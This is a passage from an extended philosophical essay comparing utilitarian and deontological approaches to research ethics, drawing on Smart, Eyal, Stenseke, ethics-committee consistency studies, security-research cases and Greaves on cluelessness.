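In 2020 Card and Smith similarly complained that machine learning researchers were leaving out most of the consequences. Researchers had proposed many mathematical definitions of fairness for systems that decide, for example, who gets a loan. Under one definition, the system has to approve the same proportion of older and younger applicants. Under another, it has to approve the same proportion of those in each group who would repay the loan. Under a third, it can't use the applicant's age. Other researchers had already shown that some of these definitions conflict, so a system normally can't satisfy them all.

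Card and Smith asked why anyone should expect people's lives to go better if a system met one of these definitions. Rules such as the ban on using age don't refer to outcomes, and Card and Smith saw them as closer to deontology. The definitions that do refer to outcomes include only those for the applicants, not for their families or neighbors, and only at the moment of the decision.

One version of Card and Smith's formula multiplies the value of whatever happens *t* steps into the future by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, all times count equally, and if γ is 0, only the immediate results count. The fairness definitions in effect set γ to 0. But a loan can pay for an education or lead to bankruptcy, and a bank could approve equal proportions of every age group in either case. Card and Smith wanted developers to consider these later effects and the option of not using an automated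 system at all.

They did not argue that consequentialism is the best moral theory. They conceded that there is no agreed way to compare one person's well-being with another's, and they called the choice of what to value a political act. They were also cautious about experimenting on people to learn. Clinical trials were their best example of justified randomization, because people largely agree on what medicine is for, the findings are likely to hold for other patients, and established safeguards protect participants. A bank that lends at random to find out who repays has none of these advantages, and it may ruin borrowers who can't afford the loan.

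### Rule worship

Suppose a researcher's best estimate is that breaking a rule would do more good than keeping it. Smart thought that anyone who cares about human happiness should break the rule in such a case, and he called refusing to do so "rule worship". His main target was rule utilitarians. He argued that because they recommend rules for making people better off, they have no reason to keep a rule when they know that keeping it will make people worse off.

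Smart rejected two replies. The first is that keeping a good rule is usually best, which is true but irrelevant if this case is an exception. The second is that we are better off if everyone keeps the rule than if nobody does. That may be true, but it is also possible for most people to keep the rule while a few don't.

A rule utilitarian could write the exception into the rule, so that "always ask for consent" becomes "always ask for consent except in circumstances C". But new exceptions will keep turning up. Smart suspected that the only rule that could deal with all of them was "maximize probable benefit", which is just act utilitarianism.

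Smart accused deontologists of heartlessness. In his example, a man dying on a desert island gets his companion to promise to give the dying man's gold to a jockey club. The companion is rescued, and since nobody else knows about the promise, he gives the gold to a hospital that needs an X-ray machine. Smart thought of the patients with painful tumors and asked who could say that the companion had done wrong. Ross had drawn the opposite lesson from his own example of two dying men. Such examples seem unlikely to settle the dispute, since each philosopher is reporting what he finds obvious.

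Smart also addressed the question behind Kant's universal law test, "What if everyone did that?" He used the philosopher Richard Brandt's example of a wartime government that asks people to heat their homes to no more than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. One man reasons that nearly everybody will comply, that his own fuel makes no difference to the war, and that he would be more comfortable at 70. Smart accepted that the man ought to turn up the heat if he can keep it secret, and that other people ought to punish him if they find out. A research team could defend secret accounts on a forum in the same way, by arguing that one experiment won't destroy the users' trust as long as other teams hold back.

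If everyone is a utilitarian and reasons like this, the plan fails, because nobody can assume that the others will comply. Smart's solution was for each person to leave the decision to chance. Let *m* be the number of people, *a* the benefit to each person who disobeys, and f(n) the damage done if exactly *n* of them disobey. Each person disobeys with the same probability *p*, which fixes the probability Pₙ that exactly *n* people will do so. The expected benefit to the community is then:

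V = Σ Pₙ × (n × a − f(n)), for n from 1 to m

They should all choose the *p* that maximizes V. Smart expected this *p* to be so close to zero that in practice everyone would obey.

One of Smart's concessions probably matters more to researchers than this calculation. He too recommended following ordinary rules in most decisions, partly because people are biased in their own favor. Someone who has promised to take the worse-paid of two jobs will easily persuade himself that he could do a great deal of good in the better-paid one. A researcher who can publish sooner if she skips consent has the same problem. The charge of rule worship applies only to people who keep a rule even though they *know* that breaking it would do more good, and her bias makes that hard for her to know.

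### Utilitarian reasons for the usual rules, and for changing them

The bioethicist Nir Eyal goes further than Smart's concession, arguing that utilitarians can account for the core norms of research ethics, often better than Kantians can.

The most important reason for utilitarians to protect and respect research participants is to preserve trust. People who distrust researchers may also avoid doctors, refuse vaccines, and decline to become organ donors for fear of being left to die, all of which is very bad for well-being. Utilitarians also have reason to insist on good science, because a badly designed study wastes money and effort without teaching anyone anything. That is a reason to stop the study even if every participant has agreed to it.

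Eyal's argument for consent draws on John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill argued that people usually know best what is good for them and care about it most, and that making one's own decisions is itself part of a good life. Eyal grants that a person's own choice will sometimes leave her worse off. Giving everyone a veto may still do the most good in the long run, because anyone who overruled people for their own good would often be mistaken.

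Asking each patient for consent works well when the decision matters a lot to her life, such as whether to take an experimental drug, but less well for harmless research on leftover blood. The patient loses hardly anything if nobody asks her, and asking thousands of patients takes time that researchers could spend on something else. A utilitarian might therefore settle for a notice in the waiting room, though a Kantian who thinks the decision belongs to the patient could not accept this.

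Eyal also thinks Kantians have trouble explaining why strangers should step in. If Peter is about to abuse Paul in an experiment, most people think Mary may stop him, and committees and courts often have to do the same. But Kantian duties don't require Mary to reduce the number of wrongs other people commit. For a utilitarian, abuse is bad whoever commits it, so anyone who can prevent it without much sacrifice has a reason to. Some Kantians have tried to account for a duty to protect strangers, but Eyal doubts that such a duty fits easily with the rest of their theory.

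A utilitarian can also criticize current practice. Committees concentrate on the risk to each participant, while she has to consider the participants as a group and everyone outside the study. If a paper could serve as instructions for making a biological weapon, it endangers people who have never heard of the research. Many Kantians are less troubled by harm that is only a side effect, or by a small risk to each of many people whom nobody can identify. A utilitarian gives that harm its full weight, and she may want to restrict what the researchers publish.

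She also has to consider the effects on animals. Researchers normally try a risky procedure on animals before they try it on people. Eyal accepts that this is sometimes sensible, but it can cause a lot of suffering and slow down the work, and he wants a more careful account of when animal testing is worth it.

Review also affects patients who are waiting for a treatment. People hold a committee responsible if a participant dies in a study it approved, but not if patients die while a good study waits for approval. Nobody records the studies that researchers never propose because they expect too much paperwork. Eyal thinks the harm from overcautious review may be far greater than the harm it prevents, since there are usually many more patients than participants. But he doesn't want lax review, because a strict committee also discourages people from proposing harmful studies. In effect he accepts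 both columns of the invented example, and without real figures it's hard to say which one describes most committees.

Eyal's other proposals concern what to study. Committees ask whether a study is reliable enough, but Eyal would also give credit for reliability beyond that threshold, because a more reliable study is better. He would also direct more money to the diseases that cause the most suffering, many of which mainly affect poor people, and less to work that is merely prestigious. Utilitarians have a clear advantage here, because a funder can use a list of side constraints to rule out studies but gets little help from it in choosing between two permissible ones.

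### Would utilitarians have approved past abuses?

In the 1960s and 1970s the public learned about experiments in which researchers had mistreated people, and some ethicists blamed utilitarian thinking. Jonas argued that if social usefulness were the standard, the quickest way to complete a risky study would be to use people who are easy to manipulate or who can't leave. If enough patients benefited, a utilitarian would seem to have no grounds for objecting.

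The act utilitarian can say that an abusive experiment is justified only if it does more good than every alternative, including the same study with willing volunteers. She also has to count what happens later. Card and Smith discuss the case of killing one patient to save five others. The five lives outweigh the one if we look only at the immediate results, but Card and Smith think it obvious that nobody would want such a policy once we consider all its consequences. People would avoid a hospital that did this.

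Smart gave a similar reply about atrocities in general. People who commit them for the sake of a better future are certain to cause misery now, while the future benefits are guesswork. Committing atrocities also brutalizes those who take part. This is a good answer when the abuse is likely to be discovered or the promised benefits are doubtful, which must be true in a great many real cases.

The philosopher H. J. McCloskey imagined a sheriff who can prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people, but only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. The usual reply is that the truth would get out and people would lose respect for the law. That reply doesn't cover every possible case, so McCloskey added that the sheriff has excellent evidence that nobody will ever find out. J. J. C. Smart admitted that a consistent utilitarian must then tell the sheriff to frame the man. He objected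 to McCloskey's description of him as "happy" to accept this, and said he hoped such a case would never arise. He added that we would be right to fear anyone who could bring himself to do it.

Doctors in a closed institution might infect patients without telling them, learn how to save hundreds of other people, and burn the records. A utilitarian counts everything the patients suffer. But if the benefits are greater and no gentler study would have worked, only side effects such as lost trust could make the experiment wrong, and here there are none because nobody finds out. Whether the doctors acted wrongly then depends on how well they kept the secret. Doctors who have already abused someone would even have a reason to hide it, since disclosure would damage trust.

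Utilitarians who accept a preference theory can add that the patients did not want to be used in this way, and that the doctors frustrated this wish even if the patients never knew. This accounts better for the harm to the patients, but a large enough benefit would still outweigh it. A deontologist has a more direct explanation, that the doctors wronged these patients whether or not anyone else lost trust.

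Smart took this objection seriously and said that the sheriff's case gave him some sympathy with the other side, but he didn't think their position was comfortable either. A deontologist has to say that the sheriff should let hundreds of people die painfully rather than frame the innocent man.

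## Are duties that do not depend on circumstances easier to apply?

The sheriff is a hard case for both theories, but most research decisions are more ordinary, and for these it may matter more which theory people can use. Prabhumoye and colleagues think deontology is easier to use. They write that rights and duties "(at their core) are not situation dependent", and that this makes them manageable in language technology. In a footnote, they contrast this with action-based utilitarianism.

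The words "at their core" matter because a duty such as "respect people's autonomy" can have the same core in every study, but what a researcher must do to fulfill it varies a great deal. The footnote is also only about act utilitarianism. Prabhumoye and colleagues think rule-based versions of consequentialism combine some of the benefits of both approaches, so they don't claim that deontology is easier than every alternative. Most act utilitarians don't recommend their criterion as a decision procedure, so the comparison is with a researcher who tries to calculate everything herself.

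A duty could be easier to apply in several senses. It might require less information or less calculation, different people might be more likely to reach the same answer, or someone outside the project might find it easier to check whether the researchers complied. A theory can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### What a researcher has to know

Duties that are flat prohibitions take less information to apply than act utilitarianism does. A researcher who refuses to run a secret experiment because people have a right to be asked doesn't need to know how many voters her findings would protect, whereas an act utilitarian would.

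Many duties depend more on circumstances. Under the consent rule that Prabhumoye and colleagues adopt, a person has to understand what is likely to happen to her, so whoever asks for her consent has to forecast it. This forecast is narrower than the utilitarian's, because it covers only what is relevant to her decision, but it can still be wrong.

Translators also need to know the situation. A translation system can replace an idiom with a similar one in the other language, explain it in plain words, or leave it out. Prabhumoye and colleagues suggest that the system should keep the friendly tone in casual conversation, but that a plain paraphrase is safer in a high-stakes business negotiation. The wrong choice could violate the user's autonomy. The duty to respect that autonomy is the same in both conversations, but nobody can follow it without knowing what the user is trying to do.

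Voice assistants are a harder case. Parents normally decide whom their child may talk to, and when they bring an assistant home they implicitly let the child talk to it. They may not realize what they have agreed to, because they see another computer, while a seven-year-old may think it has feelings. Prabhumoye and colleagues want manufacturers to tell parents this and to add a "kids mode" that parents can control. They also note that people have had only about half a century to learn how such machines affect us. So respecting the parents' authority depends partly on psychological effects that nobody fully understands yet.

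The question-answering case also depends on a forecast, and more awkwardly. The objection to developers hiding a system's uncertainty was that users would lose trust if every system hid it, and Prabhumoye and colleagues add that people would then stop using such systems.

Chatbots based on large language models now provide a rough test, because people keep using them even though they usually can't trace how a chatbot arrived at an answer. Even people thinking about research ethics consult them. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 computer security researchers about the ethics rules at their conferences (*Reflection, Education, Consistency*, 2026). One, a theorist who couldn't tell which ethics category the work belonged to, had consulted related papers and language models.

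This counts against the prediction that people abandon systems that can't explain their answers. It counts less against the moral argument, which only requires that users lose trust. Someone who uses a chatbot but checks its answers elsewhere no longer trusts it in the way its developers hoped. Many chatbots also come with a warning that they make mistakes, whereas every system in the imagined world hides its uncertainty. Still, it seems wrong to wait for data on how users behave before judging the developers. Under a plain duty not to mislead people, we could condemn them without predicting what users will do.

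Prabhumoye and colleagues' treatment of hate-speech filters has the same weakness. If every platform used a filter that looks only for offensive words, people would learn to phrase the same insults politely, and the filter would be pointless. This engineering prediction is a sensible reason to build a better filter, but it's odd to call the simpler one unethical because of it.

### How much there is to work out

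Even a researcher with all the information she could want may have too much to work out. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, the philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2023) examines how many steps a computer would need to follow various moral theories, and how fast that number grows as the problem gets bigger. He counts steps rather than seconds because a faster machine still has to take all the steps.

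Stenseke starts with an easy case, in which the consequentialist has an oracle that instantly evaluates the results of any act. She can then find the best of *n* separate acts by checking each in turn and remembering the best so far, so the work grows only in proportion to *n*.

The number of options a researcher must evaluate grows much faster if she can combine acts, because a combination may be better or worse than the sum of its parts. Paying participants and recruiting in a poor neighborhood may each be a good idea, but doing both may pressure people to join a risky study. Four possible acts give 15 combinations, or 64 if the order matters.

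Suppose a team planning a study has 20 yes-or-no choices to make, such as whether to pay people and whether to record their names. If any choice can affect the value of any other, the team has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible studies to compare. At one minute each, that would take about two years, day and night, and a 21st choice would double it. If the team instead has a list of 20 prohibitions, it can check any one study against the list in 20 minutes, at one minute per prohibition.

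The comparison isn't quite fair, since finding the best study is a different job from checking one. A utilitarian with two proposals on her desk has only two to compare. A deontologist who has no proposal yet must find one that breaks no rules, and this can be hard when the rules depend on each other. Suppose there are three:

- A study that deceives people must either debrief them afterwards or have a waiver from the committee.
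- Researchers who debrief people must keep their contact details.
- Researchers may not keep the contact details of anyone who admits to a crime.

A team that wants to study admitted shoplifters by deceiving them will therefore need a waiver. That was easy to work out, but with hundreds of rules that each link three or more choices, it may be very hard to find a study that satisfies them all, or even to tell whether one exists. This is an instance of the satisfiability problem in computer science, the first problem proved to be NP-complete.

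Roughly, P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps limited by some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of problems for which it can at least check a proposed solution that quickly. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give us fast methods for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, which is written P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved this, and Stenseke's conclusions about NP-hard problems depend on it.

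P ≠ NP would not imply that these problems take exponential time, though Stenseke tends to equate the two. The number of steps could grow faster than any fixed power of *n* but still more slowly than an exponential. For example, a method that takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps needs about 2⁴⁴ steps when *n* = 100, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰.

The invented example of a million studies doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. If each combination can have any value, and the team can only look up the values one by one, skipping any combination could mean missing the best study. Real choices depend less on each other. The font on the consent form has little to do with how much to pay participants, so a sensible team would settle most choices separately and accept a good study that may not be the best.

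Stenseke also reports that Felix Lindner and colleagues compared how hard it is to decide, under each theory, whether a given plan of action is permissible. Under a simple form of deontology, the time required grew only in proportion to the size of the problem. Under utilitarianism, the problem was PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as anything in NP and probably harder. This is about the best evidence there is for the tractability claim.

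But the computer did not have to work out its list of forbidden acts. Stenseke mainly concludes that rules take little computation to follow because somebody has already done the harder work of establishing them, by reasoning, learning from experience or collecting a great deal of moral knowledge. The advantages of rules, he writes, "can only be secured in complex ways". People find most laws easy to obey partly because courts deal with the difficult cases. He therefore thinks there is no straightforward answer to whether deontology is computationally simpler than its rivals, and that in many cases it isn't.

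Some duties that do not depend on circumstances still take a lot of work to apply. The golden rule, for example, says that you should treat others as you would like them to treat you. A researcher can easily ask whether she would accept an experiment herself, but she might not mind things that her participants would hate. If she asks whether everyone affected would accept it, she has to consider all of them. Stenseke counts 80 billion checks for two possible acts, five preferences per person and eight billion people.

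People seem to reach duty-based judgments with less effort. In a study by Greene and colleagues that Stenseke cites, participants judged moral dilemmas while doing another demanding task. The extra task slowed their utilitarian judgments but not the others. As Stenseke says, this doesn't prove that deontology as a theory is more efficient. A committee that has weeks to decide also has little reason to prefer a framework because it takes less effort.

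Doing the hard work earlier is an advantage for research guidance, because a few people can think carefully about consent and thousands of researchers can use the result. The risk, which Stenseke calls "optimistic conservatism", is that everyone assumes the rule is good because it has worked so far, and nobody compares it with the alternatives. But researchers save effort because they have a rule, and they would save just as much if rule utilitarians had written it.

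### Which duty applies

Anyone who compares a study with a list of duties must first describe the study. In a notorious computer security case, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed code to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used open-source operating system, without asking the developers first. They wanted to find out whether they could slip vulnerabilities into such a project.

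*Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Minnesota researchers didn't realize they were enrolling people in an experiment without consent. Reviewers told them to contact their university's review board, which decided that the study was not human-subjects research. The study doesn't seem to require anyone's consent if you describe it as a test of a software project's defenses, but it does if you describe it as an experiment on the people who check the code. Two people could therefore agree about the duty to ask for consent and still disagree about whether it applied.

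Kant's universal law test makes this problem worse, because it applies to maxims, and the same act fits many maxims. The Zurich team's maxim might have been "deceive people online when the topic is important", which probably fails. But the researchers could have offered "deceive the users of this one forum, once, to measure something that nobody has measured in ordinary life". If everyone adopted that maxim, little would change, because hardly anyone would ever be able to act on it.

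Kantians reply that a maxim has to contain the reasons a person really acts on. The Zurich team would presumably have used a different forum if it had suited them better, so the forum's name isn't part of their maxim. I think the test needs this requirement, but it makes the answer depend on the researcher's real reasons, which other people can't see and about which she may deceive herself. The test is also harder to apply because, as Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge, there is "considerable leeway" in deciding what counts as a conceivable or logically consistent world.

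Act utilitarians avoid this problem, at least, since a study has the same effects whatever anyone calls it.

Duties can also conflict, as Ross recognized. When security researchers find a flaw in a product, they have a duty to warn its users, but criminals can also learn from a public warning where to look. The usual compromise is to tell the manufacturer first and publish later. Hantke and colleagues' interviewees thought the field had a lot of experience with this and could have fairly definite rules. Some still wanted freedom to depart from those rules, because certain companies had broken agreements about the timing and hardware makers can take a long time to develop new products.

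Twenty duties make 190 pairs, any of which might conflict. A strict order of priority would settle every conflict in advance, but then the slightest breach of a higher duty would matter more than the gravest breach of a lower one. Duties that are all prohibitions never conflict, because a researcher can obey all of them by doing nothing. Stenseke similarly notes that the best way for a machine to follow "do not harm others" might be to do nothing at all. A set of prohibitions is therefore easy to apply, but it gives little help to someone who wants to do research.

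Sometimes there is no settled duty to apply, as Prabhumoye and colleagues concede about autonomous AI systems. They also think that respect for autonomy only partly addresses privacy, and that a separate right to privacy would be more useful. Someone would then have to decide what that right covers, such as whether reading a stranger's last 100 public posts and guessing her politics would violate it. Even if the core of the duty doesn't depend on circumstances, it doesn't settle cases like this.

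### Whether two people reach the same answer

We would therefore expect researchers to disagree a good deal, and they do. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 security researchers, several of whom also review papers, and found no standard that they all followed. Many relied on instinct and experience. One researcher would never run a study without telling people they are taking part, because "everybody has the right to know". Another thought it might be wrong to refuse to do a little harm if a lot of good would come of it. A third complained that colleagues who select papers for conferences "want it to be simple" and dislike having to consider the context.

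These people disagree partly because they start from different theories. Comparing committees that work from the same guidelines would be more revealing, and many researchers have done so. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (2015) included 61 papers on variation between ethics committees, 31 percent of its total. Several found that American review boards interpreted and applied the same guidelines differently. Some also noted that committees gave much more attention to certain criteria, such as informed consent, than to others.

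England's Health Research Authority, which coordinates 67 committees, runs exercises called Shared Ethical Debate, in which several committees review the same project. In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analyzed the minutes from two of these exercises and proposed a consistency score. They identified the top themes in each exercise, then calculated the proportion of each committee's themes that were top themes. A committee that raised ten themes, six of them top themes, would score 0.6.

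A score like this measures whether committees notice the same issues, so two committees could score equally well and still reach opposite verdicts. Trace and Kolstoe accept that ethical review "cannot be reduced to an algorithm", but they don't think this excuses committees that make inconsistent demands on researchers.

Conferences can also disagree. One of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees had seen one leading security conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. The interviewees also complained that individual conferences changed their guidelines from year to year, so some disagreements may come from changes in the rules rather than from how people apply them.

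The existing studies show that people can share a set of guidelines and still reach different verdicts. They do not prove that duties produce more disagreement than calculations of well-being would, because committees use both, weighing risks and benefits as well as checking consent. A proper comparison of the theories would give two groups of reviewers the same studies, and ask one group to apply a list of duties and the other to estimate consequences. I would guess that the duty group would agree more often about simple prohibitions, but the advantage might be small in cases like the Linux study.

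### What an outsider can check

Duties have a clearer advantage when someone outside the project wants to show that a study was wrong. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes a way for software to explain why a plan is or isn't permissible under different moral principles. If a principle forbids lying and the plan contains a lie, the lie is enough to explain why the plan is impermissible.

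In the Zurich case, an instruction falsely described users as having consented. A moderator could cite it to show that the team had breached a duty of honesty, without having to estimate how much the findings might help voters. A utilitarian critic would need to argue that some other option would have done more good, and the team could dispute the critic's estimates indefinitely.

Clearing a study takes more work than condemning it, because an outsider has to check every duty on the list against what the researchers actually did. Reviewers usually see only the paper. One reviewer told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that reviewers can't determine whether the research was ethical: "You can determine if they address the ethics issues in their write-up."

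Prabhumoye and colleagues suggest that software could help with checking. It might extract people's actions and stated reasons from documents such as transcripts of traffic stops, then compare them with a human-written list of acceptable action-reason pairs. This could catch a police officer who gives a bad reason for a decision. It would be less useful against an officer who has learned which reasons are on the list, because Kant's test is about the reasons people act on, and a transcript contains only the reasons they state.

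Security conferences have had a similar difficulty. Besides their interviews, Hantke and colleagues analyzed 99 calls for papers from the four leading conferences, going back to 1998. Two researchers independently marked every passage about ethics with 96.9 percent agreement, so people evidently find it easy to agree on whether a document *mentions* ethics.

In 2025 USENIX Security became the first of the four conferences to require an ethics section in every paper. Anyone can check whether a paper has one. In the first cycle the conference rejected over 20 percent of submissions, mainly because the section was missing. Some of those papers may have described harmless research, and an irresponsible team could satisfy the rule by including a short section.

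Several interviewees feared that people would merely comply with the rule on ethics sections. Two junior researchers said that they copied theirs from other papers or had a language model write them. A senior researcher compared the rule to strict password policies, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. But more than half of the interviewees said that ethics sections helped them think about their own research, and one had thought more about ethics for USENIX than for any other conference. Those who agreed to be interviewed about ethics are probably more interested in it than most, so the benefit may be smaller among their colleagues.

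Hantke and colleagues still recommend requiring an ethics section, with clearly defined exceptions. They suggest using four questions from the USENIX guidelines as a checklist: who the research affects, how it affects them, what the team did to reduce harm, and why it decided to go ahead. An outsider can quickly see whether the team has answered all four, but has to know a lot about the study to decide whether "the benefits outweighed the risks" is a good answer to the last one.

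## Can the consequences of research be estimated well enough to guide it?

An act utilitarian wants researchers to be able to say before starting a study that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks. Critics object that nobody can say this. A researcher runs a study because she doesn't know the result, and until she does, it's hard to estimate how much good the study will do.

Put like that, the objection is too quick. She can decide that a result would be worth having without predicting it. A drug trial is often most useful when nobody knows whether the drug works, since either answer could change what doctors prescribe. But she does need some idea of how likely each answer is and what people would do with it, and a good deal of this may be unknown. Before the Zurich experiment, for example:

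- The study might have failed. The AI comments could have persuaded nobody, or the moderators could have removed the accounts too early.
- Nobody knew who would use the result. A platform might use it to detect AI accounts, and a propagandist might use it to write better ones.
- The experiment could harm people who took no part in it, such as forum members who later stopped trusting each other.
- It would have effects for centuries. A user who stays up late arguing with a machine leaves home a little later the next morning, and this changes whom she meets.

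Philosophers have discussed the last of these most, though it sounds trivial, because very distant effects might be so large that everything else hardly matters.

### Effects that last for centuries

*Cluelessness*, by Hilary Greaves, explains why the effects of an act probably last, contrary to Smart's view that they soon fade like ripples on a pond. Suppose someone stops to help an old lady across the road. Both then reach every later point on their way home at a different time and slightly delay other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds is almost certain to change which sperm fertilizes the egg. A different child is born, who does different things and has different descendants, so the number of lives affected grows with each generation.

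Greaves uses the theory of random walks to argue that the good and bad effects probably won't cancel out. Suppose that each distant effect adds or subtracts one unit of well-being, with equal probability and independently of the others. After *n* effects, the total will on average be about 0.8 × √*n* units away from zero, which is 8 units for 100 effects and 80 units for 10,000. The total is as likely to be good as bad, and it can easily outweigh the benefit to the old lady.

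The philosopher James Lenman used this kind of reasoning against consequentialism, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) explains. The effects we can foresee are a tiny fraction of an act's actual effects. If the right act is the one with the best actual effects, then we can hardly ever tell whether anyone has acted rightly. On that view, we could not tell even in Hitler's case, because the Holocaust changed who was born afterward on an enormous scale. But we can tell that Hitler acted wrongly, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

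A utilitarian can reply by judging acts by their expected results. As Greaves points out, for every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. If we give both stories the same probability, they cancel out, and the foreseeable benefit determines which act has the higher expected value. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes add that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake.

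This reply depends on a principle of indifference, which holds that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no more reason to expect one than another. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. If you know only that a book's cover has a single color, you could give red a probability of 1/2 by dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red", or 1/10 by listing ten colors. Lenman therefore rejects the principle. Greaves thinks that some restricted version must be right because medical statistics and everyday reasoning rely on it too, although nobody has managed to state it. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) similarly argues that we can't defend the principle independently but can't reason about what to do without it. That seems to be enough reason to apply the principle to a study's accidental effects on who meets whom.

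It isn't good enough for what Greaves calls complex cluelessness. Here we have some reasons to think that one act's distant effects will be much better, other reasons to think that they will be much worse, and no clear way of weighing them. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and serious arguments that it would be bad. These arguments are not mirror images of each other, so we can't just give each side a probability of one half. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that even the accidental effects are less easy to set aside than Greaves thinks.)

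A trial of a malaria vaccine raises the same question about population. The Zurich experiment raises a similar question about the much nearer future, because there are real reasons to think that research on AI persuasion helps both propagandists and the people who try to stop them.

Greaves explores the idea that a reasonable person in this position has several probabilities in mind rather than one. Suppose a committee finds two forecasts equally reasonable. On one, running a study would produce 100 more units of well-being than not running it, and on the other, 100 fewer. Under a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on *every* reasonable forecast, so the committee may either approve the study or reject it. Under a restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better on *any* reasonable forecast, so the committee is not allowed to approve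 the study or to reject it. Since it has to do one or the other, the liberal rule is more sensible, but it doesn't help the committee choose.

Deontologists also have this problem if they give any weight to consequences, and Greaves notes that any plausible theory does. Ross's duty of beneficence is a reason to run the malaria trial only if the trial will do good. But a deontologist can still rule out some actions, such as lying to the volunteers, without having a view about the world's population.

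### Saying that the theory is only a criterion

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, answered practical objections to the theory by distinguishing a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. The philosopher Robert Frazier later granted that this effectively answers the standard objection, even if it is somewhat unappealing. Even with this distinction, an ethics committee still has to decide which studies to approve.

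A utilitarian can tell the committee to use whichever procedure has the best results, but Lenman doubts that we could know even which procedure that is if we are clueless about consequences.

*Clues for consequentialists* replies to Lenman that, for statistical reasons, we can know that certain patterns of action tend to have better results, even though we can't trace the distant effects of any single act. For example, we can compare how willing patients are to volunteer at hospitals that always ask for consent and at hospitals that don't, though we can't trace the effects of one missing consent form over 300 years. The effects of a general policy are therefore easier to estimate than those of a single exception. Such comparisons don't settle questions like the one about population, where we disagree about whether the overall pattern is good.

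### Moving to expected well-being

Other utilitarians want a theory that people can apply directly, so they recommend maximizing expected rather than actual well-being. In *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, Feldman (2006) tests this idea on an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Dr. Jill has a patient with a nasty disease. She knows that treatment B will cure him with some uncomfortable side effects. She also knows that either treatment A or treatment C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she doesn't know which is which.

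| Prescription | Value of the possible results | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A | +100 or −100, equally likely | 0 |
| B | +75 for certain | 75 |
| C | +100 or −100, equally likely | 0 |
| Nothing | −50 for certain | −50 |

Dr. Jill can be sure that another treatment would actually have better results than B, yet B is clearly the sensible choice. Choosing by expected value correctly leads her to B.

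Feldman objects that no real doctor has a table like this. To follow the procedure, she would have to list all her alternatives and every possible outcome of each, then assign every outcome a value and a probability, before she could multiply, add and compare. Feldman found that there were at least 24,000 prescription drugs in the United States, and the doctor could vary the dose or combine them. Any of these choices might lead to thousands of possible futures, and she could not give the exact value of one even if someone described it to her. Feldman calls this task "double-daunting" because finding the act with the best actual results was already daunting, and this procedure also requires probabilities.

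Greaves has a good answer to part of this. To find out which of two acts has the higher expected value, we need only the difference between the two values, so we can ignore whatever is equally likely in both cases. A committee deciding between 200 and 300 volunteers for the same trial can ask how much more reliable the result would be with 100 extra people, and how much extra risk they would bear, without forecasting the future of medicine. But the committee still has to know which effects are the same in both cases, and it may overlook a third design that is better than either.

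Feldman also objects to utilitarians who say that rough estimates will do. He asks why, if guesses are good enough for expected well-being, we should not guess at actual well-being instead. Dr. Jill's case suggests a reply, which is that the two kinds of guess can lead to different choices. If she guesses which treatment will turn out best, she will choose A or C and run an even risk of killing her patient. If she roughly estimates expected well-being, she will choose B, which is much safer. Feldman could answer that ordinary medical caution would also lead her to B, and he does recommend relying on expert advice or conventional morality in many cases.

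He concedes that calculation can make sense in unusual cases, where there are only a few alternatives, someone can look up the success rates and side effects, and there is plenty of time. Some research decisions meet these conditions. For example, a committee reviewing a large trial of a familiar drug may have weeks to approve it, reject it or ask for changes, and can consult figures from earlier trials. It would have much less data to consult when reviewing the first test of a new drug in humans.

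### Consent requires forecasts too

Deontologists can't avoid forecasting either, because informed consent depends on an estimate of what is likely to happen to the volunteer. A researcher who is far too hopeful about her own drug will mislead her patients even if she is honest with them. In the United States, assessing the risks is part of an ethics committee's job. *Challenges of Conducting Risk-Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Baugh, Bolcic-Jankovic and colleagues, 2025) notes that, under the Belmont Report, committees should distinguish the "nature, probability and magnitude of risk" as clearly as they can.

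So the objection from impracticality also applies to duties, but less strongly, because consent requires a narrower forecast than a utilitarian calculation does. The researcher can also admit ignorance. It is useful for a volunteer to know that nobody has ever taken the drug before, and she can decide for herself whether to accept a risk that nobody can measure, but a utilitarian on the committee still has to weigh that risk against the benefits.

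### How accurate the forecasts are

Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, checked how well researchers predict the outcomes of their own trials. They asked the leaders of 4,443 newly registered trials for the probability of three events and received 740 replies. By the time of their analysis, 104 of these trials had a main result, 281 had final recruitment figures, and they could tell whether 536 had finished on time.

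| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant main result in favor of the treatment | 59.6% | 43.3% |
| Recruiting the planned number of people | 78.8% | 42.7% |
| Finishing on time | 72.2% | 13.4% |

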